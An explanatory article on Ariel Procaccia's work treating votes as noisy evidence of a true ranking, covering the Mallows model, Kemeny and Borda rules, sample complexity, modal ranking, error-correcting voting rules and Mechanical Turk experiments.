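# Ariel Procaccia's Work on Voting Rules as Estimators of a True Ranking

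## Treating votes as noisy evidence of a true ranking

Epistemic social choice is the branch of voting theory that treats votes as imperfect evidence about a question with a correct answer. In the online game EteRNA, for example, players design RNA molecules that should fold into stable structures. Thousands of players propose designs each week, but a laboratory can synthesise only a few, so the players vote on which ones to make. A design's stability does not depend on the players' opinions, so a player who ranks an unstable design above a stable one is mistaken. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) trace their paper *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* to conversations with the game's inventors.

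Voting over tastes is different because there is no correct answer to find. When friends choose a restaurant, no ranking of restaurants is correct for the whole group, and the aim is a fair compromise. The economist H. Peyton Young distinguishes the two cases by whether people share an objective. The members of a central bank's board may all want the same long-run growth and disagree only about whether raising interest rates will bring it, as Young (1994) notes in *Optimal Group Decisions*. Their votes are then judgments, some of which are wrong.

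Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard and formerly at Carnegie Mellon, has studied how to recover the correct ranking from noisy votes. His main co-authors on this work were Nisarg Shah, then also at Carnegie Mellon, and Ioannis Caragiannis, then at the University of Patras. The Foresight Institute's page *Ariel Procaccia* also lists Procaccia as a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

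### The Mallows model and the Kemeny rule

The approach goes back to the marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a treatise on voting and probability in 1785. Suppose that 100 people choose between a and b, that each of them is right with probability 0.6, and that 55 choose a. By Young's calculation, this split is about 58 times as probable if a is correct as it is if b is correct. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the answer under which the observed votes are most probable, which here is a.

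When n voters rank m alternatives, with m greater than two, each vote is a ranking. The correct answer is also a ranking, called the ground truth, which nobody observes. Maximum likelihood requires a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible vote given each possible ground truth. In Condorcet's model, a voter compares every pair of alternatives and gets each pair right with the same probability p > 1/2. The comparisons are independent, so they may form a cycle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. If they do, the voter discards them all and starts again.

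This procedure can be described compactly using the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite order. A vote at distance d from the ground truth contains d wrong comparisons, so its probability is proportional to p raised to the number of right comparisons times (1 − p)^d. Dividing by a constant leaves φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. With three alternatives and p = 2/3, φ is 1/2. A voter then reports the ground truth with probability 8/21, or about 0.38, and each additional reversed pair halves the probability of a vote.

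The maximum likelihood estimate under this model is the ranking with the smallest total distance from the votes, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule returns. Votes are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the probability of all n votes given a ranking is φ raised to that ranking's total distance from the votes, divided by a constant that is the same for every ranking. Since φ is below 1, this probability is highest when the total distance is smallest. This holds for every p above 1/2, so using the rule doesn't require knowing how accurate the voters are.

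For example, five voters might rank three alternatives as abc, abc, acb, bac and cab. The table shows the total distance of each possible true ranking from these votes. The last column shows the ranking's probability given the votes, if p = 2/3 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand.

| Possible ground truth | Total distance | Likelihood relative to abc | Probability given the votes |
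|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| acb | 5 | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| bac | 7 | 1/8 | 0.07 |
| cab | 8 | 1/16 | 0.04 |
| bca | 10 | 1/64 | 0.01 |
| cba | 11 | 1/128 | below 0.01 |

The Kemeny rule returns abc, which is twice as likely as acb to produce these votes but still has a 0.42 probability of being wrong. Most of the uncertainty is about the order of b and c, on which the voters split three to two. The probability that a is the best of the three is 0.88.

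Here majorities agree with abc on every pair. Condorcet knew that majorities can also form a cycle, and Young works through one of his examples with 60 voters, where 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a, so 25 prefer a to c. The ranking abc agrees with 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the individual comparisons. The estimate is bca, which agrees with 104, the most of any ranking. With three alternatives, this method always breaks a cycle by reversing its narrowest majority.

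Condorcet solved the problem for three alternatives and seems to have become confused beyond that. Young (1988) gave the general solution in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. It is a rule that the mathematician John Kemeny had already proposed in 1959 for another purpose. Kemeny wanted a ranking that represents a set of differing opinions in the way that a median represents a set of numbers. The Kemeny rule can therefore be justified as a compromise even where there is no true ranking to estimate.

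### Recovering the ranking, the winner or a shortlist

A laboratory that needs one stable molecule does not need to know the order of the designs it rejects. Estimating the whole ranking and taking the top entry can give the wrong winner. Young found that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it in each vote. In the five votes above, a has 8 points, b has 4 and c has 3. Plurality, the most familiar voting rule, counts only first places and gives them 3, 1 and 1.

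An example Condorcet devised to attack the Borda count shows that the two aims can favor different candidates. Among 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40, Peter beats Jack by 60 to 21, and Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, Jack, but the Borda count puts Paul ahead of Peter, by 109 points to 101. Condorcet thought this absurd because Peter has a majority over each of the others, and how Peter and Paul fare against Jack should have no bearing on which of the two is better.

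Under the Mallows model, the candidate most likely to be best depends on how accurate the voters are. The ranking Peter, Paul, Jack is at a total distance of 73 from the votes, and Peter, Jack, Paul is at 130. Paul, Peter, Jack is at 74, and Paul, Jack, Peter is at 113. The probability that Peter is best is proportional to φ^73 + φ^130, and the probability that Paul is best to φ^74 + φ^113. If voters are fairly accurate, the terms with the larger exponents are negligible and Peter is the better guess. At p = 0.6 the odds are about three to two in his favor. If voters are barely better than a coin toss, the rankings with Jack second also matter, and the one with Paul first is much closer to the votes. At p = 0.51, Paul is best with probability 0.50 and Peter with probability 0.48. The better guess changes at a p of about 0.515, though Peter, Paul, Jack remains the most likely ranking throughout.

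The Borda count emerges in general for a similar reason. When φ is 1 − ε for a very small ε, φ^d is close to 1 − εd. Summing this over all the rankings that put a first gives a constant minus ε times the sum of their distances from the votes. Among those rankings, any pair that does not include a appears in both orders equally often, so these pairs contribute the same total whatever a is. The sum therefore depends on a only through the comparisons between a and the other alternatives, and the number of these that a wins across the votes is its Borda score.

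Procaccia and colleagues extended this argument from choosing one winner to choosing a set of k alternatives, which is what EteRNA's laboratory needs. They considered three aims: including the best alternative in the set, matching the true top k exactly, and listing the true top k in the right order. All three are NP-hard in general, so computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any of them. When noise is high enough, however, choosing the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores is optimal for the first two.

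For the ordered list, the optimal method under high noise scores each list by adding the Borda scores of its k alternatives and subtracting the number of individual comparisons that contradict its order, then selects the list with the highest score. When k = 1 there is nothing to subtract, so the result is the Borda winner. When k = m every list has the same sum of Borda scores, so only the disagreements matter and the result is the Kemeny ranking. Values of k in between give a chain of voting rules connecting the two. In Condorcet's example, the method selects Paul when k = 1, but Peter followed by Paul when k = 2. That list scores 210 − 40 = 170, against 169 for the reverse order.

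A weakness of these theorems is that they require extremely high noise. The proof for including the best alternative covers values of φ above 1 − 2^(−nm(m−1)/2). For ten votes on ten alternatives, φ must be within 2^(−450) of 1, where the votes carry practically no information. The switch at 0.515 shows that this condition is sufficient but far from necessary, but the case for using these rules in practice rests on simulations. With ten alternatives, ten voters and p = 0.55, the Borda count included the best alternative more often than plurality, the Kemeny rule and several other rules did, and was almost indistinguishable from the true optimum. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller because most rules did well. The simulated votes came from the Mallows model, so these results compare rules under that model and are not evidence that people err in the way it describes.

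EteRNA's players each approve up to eight designs rather than ranking them, and the designs with the most approvals go to the laboratory. Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, proved that if voters approve the top k alternatives of a ranking drawn from the Mallows model, the alternatives with the most approvals are exactly the ones most likely to be best. This can fail if the model uses a measure of distance other than Kendall tau, because it may then matter which other alternatives a voter approved alongside a given one. On real votes from paid online workers, a rule fitted to the observed errors was at most 4.5% more accurate than counting approvals.

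### Which common rules are estimators

Young derived a voting rule from a noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, worked in the opposite direction, asking which common voting rules are maximum likelihood estimators under some noise model. They required votes to be independent and identically distributed given the correct outcome. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because the noise model could assign probability zero to every set of votes on which the rule errs.

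Their negative results rest on a simple test. If two separate groups of votes each make the same outcome most likely, the combined votes must too, because the groups' probabilities multiply. A rule that returns the same outcome for both groups but a different one for the combined votes cannot be an estimator.

Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, fails this test as a way of finding the winner. In one set of 13 votes, three rank the alternatives cab, four abc and six bac. The rule eliminates c, whose votes pass to a, and a wins 7 to 6. A second set of 13 votes, identical except that b and c are swapped, also elects a. When the two sets are combined, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first.

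Conitzer and Sandholm found that plurality, the Borda count and every other rule that awards points by position are estimators for both the winner and the ranking. Single transferable vote is an estimator for the ranking only, and Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs are estimators for neither. In *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, Pivato (2011) showed more generally that, subject to a technical condition that treats outcomes evenly, a rule is an estimator exactly when each vote adds points to each possible outcome and the outcome with the most points wins. The proof takes logarithms to turn a product of probabilities into a sum of points. The Kemeny rule fits this description if the outcomes are whole rankings and each vote subtracts one point from a ranking for every pair of candidates on which they disagree.

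Being an estimator for some noise model is only weak support for a voting rule, since the model may be implausible. In Conitzer and Sandholm's model for plurality, a voter is twice as likely to submit any given ranking that puts the best alternative first as any given ranking that doesn't, and so is as likely to put the best alternative last as second. They saw this as a reason to write the model down, so that people can dispute its assumptions and change them.

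The answer depends on the assumptions, however. The most likely ranking behind Condorcet's 81 votes is Peter, Paul, Jack under the Mallows model, but Paul, Peter, Jack under the noise model that Conitzer and Sandholm constructed for ranking by Borda count. The best rule also depends on how accurate each voter is. Young reports that if two members of a five-person committee are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%, the best rule for a yes-or-no question gives each of the stronger members about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker one. The assumption that votes are independent is also doubtful in EteRNA, where designs that receive votes early become more visible and so collect more votes.

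People analyzing a set of votes rarely know which noise model produced them. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) object that each noise model has only one maximum likelihood estimator, so insisting on it rules out nearly all other voting rules, whatever their merits. They ask how many votes a rule needs to find the true ranking and how wide a range of noise models it works for, rather than whether it is the best rule for a single model.

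## How many votes are needed, and for which kinds of error

Someone who hires online workers to rank alternatives pays for every vote. Caragiannis and colleagues define a rule's sample complexity as the smallest number of votes it needs to return the true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that ranking is. With ε = 0.05, the rule must be right at least 95% of the time, even for the true ranking on which it does worst.

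Under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer votes than the Kemeny rule with random tie-breaking. The Kemeny rule is the maximum likelihood estimator, so it has the highest average accuracy over the possible true rankings. It is also equally accurate for all of them, because the model treats all alternatives alike and relabeling the alternatives turns any true ranking into any other. Its worst-case accuracy therefore equals its average accuracy, and no other rule can have a better worst case. Without this symmetry, a maximum likelihood estimator can fail completely on some truths. Suppose there are three possible truths and four possible observations. The first truth produces the observations with probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the second with 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the third with 1/4 each. The first truth is never the most likely explanation of a single observation, so an estimator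 given one observation never returns it.

### Rules that follow pairwise majorities

Computing the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so it is useful to know whether simpler rules do nearly as well. Caragiannis and colleagues define a rule as pairwise-majority consistent if it returns a ranking whenever a majority of voters agrees with that ranking on every pair. The Kemeny rule qualifies, and so do four other well-known rules:

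- Copeland's method ranks alternatives by how many others each one beats by a majority.
- The Slater rule returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities.
- Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- Schulze's method compares two alternatives by the strongest chain of pairwise wins leading from each to the other.

These rules can give different rankings only when pairwise majorities tie or form a cycle. Copeland's method and ranked pairs failed Conitzer and Sandholm's test for maximum likelihood estimators, but under the Mallows model every rule in the family recovers the true ranking with on the order of ln(m/ε) votes.

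The proof begins with one pair of alternatives, a and b, where a is truly better. Swapping a and b in any vote that ranks a above b increases the vote's Kendall tau distance from the ground truth by at least 1, so the new vote is at most φ times as probable. Summing over all such votes shows that a random voter ranks the pair correctly with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), which equals p. The expected margin δ, the share of voters who are right minus the share who are wrong, is therefore at least 2p − 1. It is exactly 2p − 1 for alternatives next to each other in the ground truth and larger for those further apart.

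Now count each vote as +1 if it has the pair right and −1 if it has it wrong. The majority fails only if the average of these numbers is zero or less, which is at least δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expectation, puts the chance of this at no more than 2e^(−nδ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any majority fails is below m²e^(−nδ²/2). This is at most ε when

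n ≥ (2/δ²) ln(m²/ε).

If no majority fails, every pairwise-majority consistent rule returns the ground truth.

Suppose voters rank 30 molecule designs with p = 0.6, and the result should be right with probability 0.95. Then δ is 0.2, and 50 × ln(18,000), or about 490 votes, are enough. With 300 designs, about 720 votes are enough. But with the original 30 designs and p = 0.51, the number rises to about 49,000. The voters' accuracy therefore matters much more than the number of alternatives.

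The printed proof has 1/(2δ²) where the formula above has 2/δ², which would reduce the 490 votes to 123. The error comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality as if each vote's contribution had a range of length 1, when it varies from −1 to 1. With 123 votes, the chance that the majority is wrong on at least one of the 29 pairs of neighbors is about 0.3. The correction changes only the constant, so the number of votes needed still grows logarithmically.

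The corrected number of votes is guaranteed to be enough, but fewer may do. Almost all the risk of error comes from the 29 pairs of alternatives that are next to each other in the true ranking, and a direct calculation for those pairs suggests that about 210 votes would be enough.

Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth. Every ranking has m − 1 neighbors that differ from it by one swap of adjacent alternatives. A single vote is at most 1/φ times as likely under one of two neighboring rankings as under the other, so n votes together are at most (1/φ)^n times as likely. If a rule returns the true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever ranking is true, then it also returns each neighbor of the true ranking with probability at least φ^n(1 − ε). These m − 1 errors can have a total probability of at most ε, so any rule needs at least 16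 votes in the example.

The number of votes needed is closer to 490 than to 16. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, base a lower bound on many separate pairs of neighbors, and the same idea works here. If we knew the whole ranking of 30 designs except for the order within each of 15 such pairs, the best method would be to follow the majority on each pair, and getting all 15 right with probability 0.95 would take about 180 votes. Rules that follow majorities are therefore close to the best possible in this example, as well as in how fast the number of votes they need grows.

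Few people can rank 30 designs, so Fotakis and colleagues extended the Mallows model to voters who each rank only some of the alternatives. They found that the number of votes needed depends on how often voters compare each pair. If every pair appears together on at least a tenth of the ballots, ten times as many votes as with complete rankings are enough, or about 4,900 in the example. If each ballot contains two designs, covering all 435 pairs takes about 213,000 ballots. Longer ballots reduce the number of voters needed, but the lower bound shows that they do not substantially reduce the number of comparisons needed per pair. In simulations with 20 alternatives, the number of votes needed was inversely proportional to how often pairs appeared together.

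### Plurality and the Borda count

The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with m. Under the Mallows model, each alternative is φ times as likely to come first in a vote as the one just above it in the ground truth. With 30 designs and p = 0.6, the best design comes first in a third of the votes, but the second worst does so about once in 256,000 votes and the worst about once in 383,000. Until one of these two comes first in some vote, plurality gives no information about their order. Caragiannis and colleagues' bound implies that plurality needs at least about 69,000 votes to return the whole ranking with probability 0.95, and each additional alternative multiplies this minimum by 1.5.

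The true requirement is much higher, because one vote that puts either of the two worst designs first is not enough to order them. When one of them comes first, it is the better of the two only 60% of the time. Ordering them with 95% confidence takes about 65 such votes, and getting that many takes roughly ten million votes in all.

This result concerns the whole ranking, and plurality does far better at finding the winner. In the same example, it puts the best design first with probability 0.95 after about 120 votes. The result for whole rankings is compatible with earlier work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg, which suggested that plurality was not far from optimal in a setting with a single correct alternative.

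Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Borda count needs at most on the order of m² ln(m/ε) votes. The proof covers every rule that, like Borda, gives each position more points than the next. The bound grows with the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest gap in points between adjacent positions. Borda's gaps are all equal, so its bound is the lowest the proof gives. The proof does not cover plurality, which gives every position below the first the same number of points.

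For moderate numbers of alternatives, these bounds do not establish that Borda beats plurality. With 30 designs, the formula in the proof guarantees success for Borda only after about 415,000 votes, while the minimum for plurality is 69,000. Plurality's minimum grows exponentially, but it exceeds Borda's guarantee only when there are at least 36 alternatives. Borda probably needs far fewer votes than the formula gives, because the formula allows for votes that put two neighboring alternatives at opposite ends of the ranking. Under the Mallows model, the chance that an alternative moves t places falls exponentially with t.

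### Noise models other than Mallows

All these figures assume the Mallows model, but people's actual errors may not follow it. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore consider a much wider class of noise models, which they call monotonic. A noise model is monotonic for a given measure of distance between rankings if votes closer to the ground truth are always more probable than votes farther away, and votes at equal distances are equally probable.

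For instance, suppose the ground truth is abc and the distance is Kendall tau. A monotonic model could assign probability 0.30 to abc, 0.20 to each of the two rankings at distance 1, 0.12 to each of the two at distance 2, and 0.06 to cba. The ratios between successive probabilities vary, whereas in a Mallows model they would all equal φ. A voter still ranks a above b with probability 0.62, b above c with the same probability, and a above c with probability 0.70, so with enough votes the pairwise majorities recover the ground truth.

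No fixed number of votes is enough for every monotonic model, because a model may give different rankings almost equal probabilities. Caragiannis and colleagues instead require a rule to be accurate in the limit, meaning that its probability of returning the ground truth tends to 1 as votes accumulate. This is a weak requirement, since even plurality meets it under the Mallows model. It is harder for a rule to be accurate in the limit for every noise model that is monotonic for a given distance.

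They introduced a second family, based on positions rather than pairs, to cover rules such as plurality and Borda. One alternative position-dominates another if more voters put it first, more put it in their top two, and so on down to the top m − 1. A rule is position-dominance consistent if it returns any ranking in which each alternative position-dominates all those below it. The family includes every rule that awards points by position. It also includes the Bucklin rule, which ranks each alternative by the smallest k for which a majority of voters put it in their top k.

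No rule belongs to both families. The proof is a single set of 11 votes:

| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 2 | bac |
| 3 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Majorities prefer a to b by 6 to 5, a to c by 6 to 5, and b to c by 9 to 2, so a pairwise-majority consistent rule must return abc. But b is ranked first on five ballots, a on four and c on two, and b is in the top two on nine ballots, a on eight and c on five, so a position-dominance consistent rule must return bac. If both families of rules are accurate in the limit, such conflicts must disappear as the number of votes grows.

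Caragiannis and colleagues call a distance majority-concentric if, for every k and every pair of alternatives, at least half of the rankings within distance k of the ground truth have that pair in the correct order. They proved that a distance is majority-concentric exactly when all pairwise-majority consistent rules are accurate in the limit for every noise model that is monotonic for that distance.

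We can see why by generating votes in two steps: choose a value of k at random, then choose a ranking at random from those within distance k of the ground truth. Every monotonic noise model is equivalent to a procedure of this kind. If the distance is majority-concentric, each k gives the correct order of a pair at least an even chance. When k is 0, the vote is the ground truth, so the overall chance is better than even and the majority is correct in the long run. If the property fails for some k, a noise model can spread almost all its probability evenly over the rankings within that distance. In the long run, the majority will then order some pair wrongly, and at least one rule in the family will return the wrong ranking.

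The matching condition for position-dominance consistent rules compares how often alternatives appear near the top. For every k and j, among the rankings within distance k, the better of two alternatives must be in the top j places at least as often as the worse one, and strictly more often for some k. Kendall tau distance satisfies both conditions, and so do two other common measures. The footrule distance adds up how many places each alternative has moved, and the maximum displacement distance takes the largest such move.

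Some voting rules fail under other natural distances, such as the Cayley distance, which is the smallest number of exchanges that turns one ranking into another, where the exchanged alternatives need not be adjacent. If the ground truth is abc, then bac and cba are both one exchange away, and bca and cab are both two away. Under any monotonic model for this distance, b and c are therefore equally likely to come first in a vote, so plurality cannot order them better than chance, however many votes there are. Pairwise majorities still recover the true ranking in this three-alternative case.

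### The most frequent vote

In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) found a rule that works for every distance, so it can be used without knowing which distance describes people's errors. The modal ranking rule returns the ranking that the most voters submitted. It is accurate in the limit for every monotonic noise model because the ground truth, at distance 0 from itself, is closer than any other ranking. This makes the ground truth the most probable vote, and with enough votes it becomes the most frequent.

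They also proved that no other rule in a very large class has this property. The class contains both families above and almost all generalized scoring rules, which convert each vote into a list of numbers, add up the lists and choose a ranking using only the order of the totals. The class excludes those that return one ranking for nearly all vote shares around a given point but do something else at the point itself. Single transferable vote, maximin and the other common rules known to be generalized scoring rules all belong to the class if they break ties at random. The uniqueness result applies whenever one ranking is strictly the most frequent, since tie handling does not matter in the limit.

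For generalized scoring rules, the proof builds a noise model from any set of votes in which one ranking is the most frequent. That ranking is the ground truth, and each ranking's probability is its share of the votes. One can always construct a distance for which this model is monotonic. As more votes are drawn from the model, their shares approach those of the original set, so a rule that is accurate in the limit must return the most frequent ranking for nearly all shares close to these. The technical condition then implies that the rule also returns this ranking for the original set.

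A separate example rules out pairwise-majority consistent rules. Suppose the true ranking is bac, and voters report bac with probability 4/9, abc with probability 3/9 and acb with probability 2/9. In the long run, 5/9 of voters prefer a to b, 7/9 prefer b to c, and all prefer a to c. Every pairwise-majority consistent rule therefore returns abc, while the modal ranking rule correctly returns bac.

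This noise model is monotonic only for a distance built to fit it. The vote acb reverses two pairs of the ground truth and has probability 2/9, but bca reverses only one and never occurs. Under Kendall tau distance, bca would have to be as common as abc. Robustness to every distance therefore protects against some quite implausible errors, and someone willing to assume that voters usually get each pair right doesn't need it.

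The modal ranking rule also violates the requirement that extra support should never hurt an alternative. Suppose five voters report abc and four report acb, so the result is abc. If two of the five then move b to first place, acb becomes the most frequent vote and b falls from second to last. Caragiannis and colleagues reply that this requirement was designed for combining subjective opinions rather than for finding a true ranking.

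The main practical drawback is the number of votes needed. *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the constant that divides φ^d in the Mallows model as (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)⋯(1 + φ + ⋯ + φ^(m−1)). The probability that a voter reports the exact ground truth is 1 divided by this product. With ten alternatives and p = 0.6, about one vote in 4,200 matches the truth, and each of the nine neighboring rankings is two-thirds as common. With a few hundred votes, most rankings that appear at all will appear only once, so the rule has almost no basis for choosing among them. It would need several hundred thousand votes to return the truth with probability 0.95, whereas 380 are enough for any pairwise-majority consistent rule if the Mallows model is correct.

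## What to do when people's errors do not fit the model

One way to check a noise model is to have people rank things whose true order the researcher already knows. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) did this in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one task, workers put four pictures in order from the fewest dots to the most. The first picture had 200 dots, too many to count easily, and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before, depending on the difficulty level. In the other task, workers were given four sliding puzzles with numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, and ordered them from the one solvable in the fewest moves to the one that needed the most. Each puzzle in a set needed three more moves than the one before, and harder sets started farther from the solution.

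Each task had four difficulty levels, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings per set, or 3,200 rankings in all. Mao and colleagues then drew random groups of ten voters and counted the mistakes each voting rule made. They compared plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and maximin. Maximin compares each alternative with every other one and scores it by the smallest number of voters who prefer it in any of these comparisons. A fifth method fitted the Thurstone model, in which each voter sees every alternative's true quality plus a normally distributed error.

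They also simulated votes from the Mallows and Thurstone models, again with four alternatives and ten voters. In the simulations, plurality picked the wrong winner more often than the other rules, and Borda was among the best. With real people, Borda was consistently among the worst, while plurality was never the worst. Some of the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). However, the tests may overstate the evidence, because the groups of voters at a given level were all drawn from the same 40 sets and so overlapped.

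For whole rankings, the results with real votes were closer to the simulations. Plurality and maximin made the most mistakes with both simulated and real votes, and none of the other three methods was clearly best with real votes. Mao and colleagues still support the common use of plurality to choose a single alternative, especially since voters need only name their favorite.

Large differences in workers' effort may partly explain the results of the puzzle task, since the Mallows model gives every voter the same accuracy. Most workers compared the puzzles in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, and a few wrote programs to solve them. Effort explains the dots task less well, because workers had no obvious way to do better than judging by eye, yet the results were similar. The experiment shows that the standard models can mispredict which rule is best at finding the winner, but it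 doesn't show which of their assumptions is responsible.

PrefLib, an online library of voting data, provides the dot votes as *Mechanical Turk Dots* (2014), which has about 800 rankings for each difficulty level but pools the 40 sets. De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, used these votes to study a separate problem. Even when the noise model is right, the most likely ranking may not be the best one to return. Suppose all we know about three alternatives is that a is better than b. The rankings abc, acb and cab are then equally likely. But acb differs from each of the other two by one pair, while abc and cab differ from each other by two. Returning acb therefore gives an expected error of 2/3 of a pair, compared with 1 for either of the others.

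On the dot votes, Copeland's method made smaller errors than the Kemeny rule when each alternative had a 70% chance of being missing from a vote. At that rate, about 65% of votes on four alternatives contain no comparison, so this result applies to very sparse votes.

### Correcting a limited amount of error

In *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016) assume no noise model, only that the average distance between the votes and the ground truth is at most some number t. Within that limit, the errors can take any form, including the most damaging one. Error-correcting codes let a receiver recover a message after noise changes a limited number of its symbols. Here, each vote is a damaged copy of the same message, the ground truth.

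The rule first lists every ranking whose average distance from the votes is at most t, any of which could be the ground truth. It then returns the ranking whose distance from the farthest ranking on the list is smallest.

For the five votes used earlier (abc, abc, acb, bac and cab), the average distance to the votes is 0.8 for abc, 1.0 for acb, 1.4 for bac, 1.6 for cab, 2.0 for bca and 2.2 for cba. If t is 1.5, the possible true rankings are abc, acb and bac. The rule returns abc because it differs from each of the other two by one pair, while acb and bac differ from each other by two. If the assumption about t is correct, this answer has at most one pair in the wrong order.

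The answer can change with t:

| Assumed t | Candidates | Ranking returned | Greatest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | abc | abc | 0 |
| 1.0 | abc, acb | abc or acb | 1 |
| 1.5 | abc, acb, bac | abc | 1 |
| 1.6 | abc, acb, bac, cab | abc or acb | 2 |
| 2.0 | all except cba | abc | 2 |
| 2.2 | all six | any | 3 |

If t is below 0.8, there are no candidates, so the assumption must be false.

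The ranking returned is always within 2t of the ground truth, whatever the number of votes and whichever measure of distance we use. By the triangle inequality, the distance between any two candidate rankings is at most the sum of their distances from any vote. Averaged over all the votes, that sum is at most t + t, so no two candidates are more than 2t apart. The greatest distance from the ranking returned to a candidate is no larger than the greatest distance from any one candidate to another, so it is also at most 2t. The ground truth is one of the candidates, so the ranking returned is within 2t of it.

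This argument also covers the Kemeny ranking. It has the smallest average distance from the votes, so it is a candidate whenever any ranking is, and it is within 2t of the ground truth even if nobody knows t. The new rule gives the smallest possible guaranteed bound on the error for the votes received, while the Kemeny ranking's error can be up to twice that bound.

The 2t guarantee is weak when voters are only moderately accurate. Suppose votes on ten alternatives do come from a Mallows model with p = 0.6. The average vote then has about 11.6 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, so the guarantee allows about 23 wrong pairs. A random ranking would have 22.5 on average. Yet the Kemeny rule would usually recover the exact ranking from a few hundred such votes. The guarantee is weaker because it does not assume that errors in different votes tend to cancel out.

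No rule can guarantee a much smaller error without such an assumption. Suppose half the voters report the ground truth and the other half swap its top two alternatives, so that t is 1/2. The two rankings are equally common, so there is no way to tell from the votes which is correct. Whatever ranking the rule returns could be wrong about one pair, which is an error of 2t.

Procaccia and colleagues extend this example to larger errors. They choose groups of adjacent alternatives with 2t pairs inside the groups in total, and let half the voters reverse the order within every group. Any ranking that keeps the groups in place disagrees with exactly one half of the voters on each of these pairs, so its average distance from the votes is t and it is a candidate. For any ranking a rule returns, some candidate has the opposite order within every group and is at least 2t away. This works for an even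 number of votes when 2t is a whole number and t is at most (m/12)². Similar results hold for the footrule, maximum displacement and Cayley distances, and for most values of t when the number of votes is large and odd.

Finding the best ranking is computationally hard in general, because for a small enough t the only candidate is the Kemeny ranking, which is itself hard to compute. With ten alternatives a computer can check all 3.6 million rankings, and few people could rank many more than ten. For longer lists, a faster method is to return the submitted vote with the smallest total distance from the other votes, which is always within 3t of the ground truth. The votes are at an average distance of at most t from the ground truth, so by the triangle inequality two votes are on average at most 2t apart. The returned vote has the smallest average distance from all the votes, so that distance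 is also at most 2t. By the triangle inequality again, its distance from the ground truth is at most 2t plus the votes' own average distance of at most t.

Returning a vote at random gives an expected error of at most t, which is lower than the 2t and 3t guarantees. But this is only an average, and a single draw may return one of the worst rankings submitted, whereas the guarantees hold every time.

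Someone who sets the bound below its correct value, t, may exclude the ground truth from the candidates. As long as some candidate remains, the ranking returned is still within 4t of the ground truth, because both are at most 2t from the Kemeny ranking.

### The test on the Mechanical Turk votes

Procaccia and colleagues compared their rule with 11 others, including plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule, Copeland's method, maximin and the modal ranking rule, on the dot and puzzle votes. When they set t to the true average error of each set of votes, the new rule's rankings were significantly closer to the ground truth than those of any other rule on both tasks, with similar results for all four measures of distance. This is notable because rules designed for the worst case, as this one was, often do poorly on average.

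However, they calculated the true average error from the answer key, which someone using the rule in practice would not have. They call this "somewhat optimistic", and it gives the rule a considerable advantage. If the ground truth is closer to the votes than any other ranking is, the true average error is the smallest t that leaves any candidate ranking. The ground truth is then the only candidate, so the rule must return it. The new rule is therefore right whenever the Kemeny rule is right without a tie.

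The new rule can also be right when the Kemeny rule is wrong. In the five-vote example, suppose the ground truth is acb. The true average error is then 1.0, and the table shows that the new rule ties abc and acb at that value. If it breaks ties at random, it has an even chance of being right, whereas the Kemeny rule always returns abc.

They also tested inaccurate values of t at one difficulty level. The new rule stayed ahead when t was moderately too high, but could lose its lead when t was too low. They measured the error in t relative to the gap between the true average error and the smallest average distance of any ranking from the votes. When the true ranking is the closest one to the votes, this gap is zero, so even their overestimates equal the true value. This test therefore also depends on knowing the true ranking. A fairer test would estimate t from some sets of pictures with known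 dot counts and then use it on new sets.

In 2016 Procaccia, Shah and two others launched RoboVote, a free website for group decisions. Spice (2016) reports in *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods* that the site's methods for factual questions, such as which company will earn the most next quarter, make no assumptions about the structure of voters' errors.

### Voters who influence one another

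Most noise models treat votes as independent, but people who talk to each other may make the same mistakes. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, model this with a network in which each link is a conversation between two voters. Each conversation produces an estimate of every alternative's quality, drawn from a normal distribution around the true quality. Voters rank the alternatives by a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations. Two voters who talk to each other share an estimate, so their votes are correlated.

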